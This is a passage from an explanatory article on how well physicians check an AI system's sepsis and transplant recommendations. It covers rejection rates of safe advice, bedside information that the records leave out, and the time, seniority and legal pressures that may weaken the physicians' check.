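Physicians stopped 29% of the safe recommendations, which shows one possible drawback of caution. If only 10 of every 1,000 recommendations were unsafe, and physicians stopped safe and unsafe advice at the same rates as in the simulation, they would stop about 8 unsafe recommendations and 287 safe ones. Not all of those 287 decisions would be mistakes, since a safe dose is not necessarily the best one, but a hospital could not assume that the system had failed each time a physician rejected its advice.

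Some clinicians in Sivaraman's study rejected early vasopressors because guidelines usually call for fluid first. "We never jump straight to vasopressors," one of them said. They may have been right about those patients, but the conflict with normal practice did not by itself show that the advice was wrong.

The effect of ignoring good advice is easier to measure when the outcome is known. *Algorithm, Human, or the Centaur* (Orfanoudaki, Saghafian and colleagues) compared medical experts with a model that predicted which transplant patients would return to hospital within 30 days. With the same information, the model had an AUC of 0.84 and the experts had an AUC of 0.55, only slightly better than guessing. Seeing the model's predictions improved the experts' estimates, but they gave the predictions little weight and remained less accurate than the model alone.

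Such mistakes will matter more as systems improve. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) reports that large language models have outperformed physicians in treatment recommendations as well as diagnosis. Their success makes a physician's disagreement weaker evidence that a system is wrong than it used to be. It does not show that the AI Clinician's doses are right, because language models learn differently from policies fitted to hospital records.

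### What physicians know that the records leave out

The best reason to keep a physician in charge is that they can examine the patient. Eleven of the 24 clinicians in Sivaraman's study said they would want more information from the bedside. To decide how much fluid to give, for instance, they might raise the patient's legs and watch how the circulation responds, or look at the heart with ultrasound. Several also wanted to see how ill the patient looked.

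Ji and colleagues described two of the AI Clinician's errors in detail. A physician at the bedside could have prevented both. The notes recorded that the heart surgery patient had fluid in the lungs and that the cancer patient had chosen comfort care, but the system's inputs included neither fact.

Clinicians' judgement can help even when it is less accurate than the model. Orfanoudaki and colleagues built a second model that imitated the experts' estimates and fed its output into the original model, which raised the AUC by 2.42%. The experts paid more attention to average blood sugar and a history of diabetes, while the original model relied mainly on how much blood sugar varied. This suggests a way to use clinicians' knowledge without asking them to approve or reject every prediction.

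### Why the check may weaken in practice

Physicians on real wards work under more pressure than those in these experiments did. Sokol, Fackler and Vogt argue in *Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making* (2025) that time pressure encourages doctors to stick to a first impression or settle on an answer too early. A system that presents a finished conclusion may add to the problem by giving doctors an answer before they have worked one out. Asking physicians to choose a dose before they see the advice, as the Imperial simulation did, could help, but that study had no comparison group that saw the advice first.

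Junior staff may find it especially hard to object to wrong advice. In interviews for *Healthcare Professionals’ Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan*, 17 of 22 professionals worried about AI giving wrong answers with confidence, and a consultant surgeon said that a junior doctor might not feel able to question such an answer. In the Imperial simulation, junior physicians asked for a second opinion in 70% of cases and seniors in 28%. A second opinion is a useful safeguard only if a senior colleague is free to look at the patient.

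Malpractice law may also push doctors to agree with AI advice. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, reports research suggesting that doctors who reject AI advice may be more likely to lose a malpractice case. A doctor who expects this has a reason to follow a doubtful recommendation, even though regulators hold doctors responsible for catching its errors.

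Physicians may also get out of practice at making these decisions. Sokol and colleagues warn that systems which supply ready-made answers can erode the value of expertise, but they did not measure any loss of skill. The experiments on treatment advice cannot show whether skill declines, because each physician took part in only one session. A doctor who had chosen vasopressor doses for ten years could recognise an extreme one in the simulation, but nobody has yet tested whether a doctor who had spent those years approving a system's doses would do as well.
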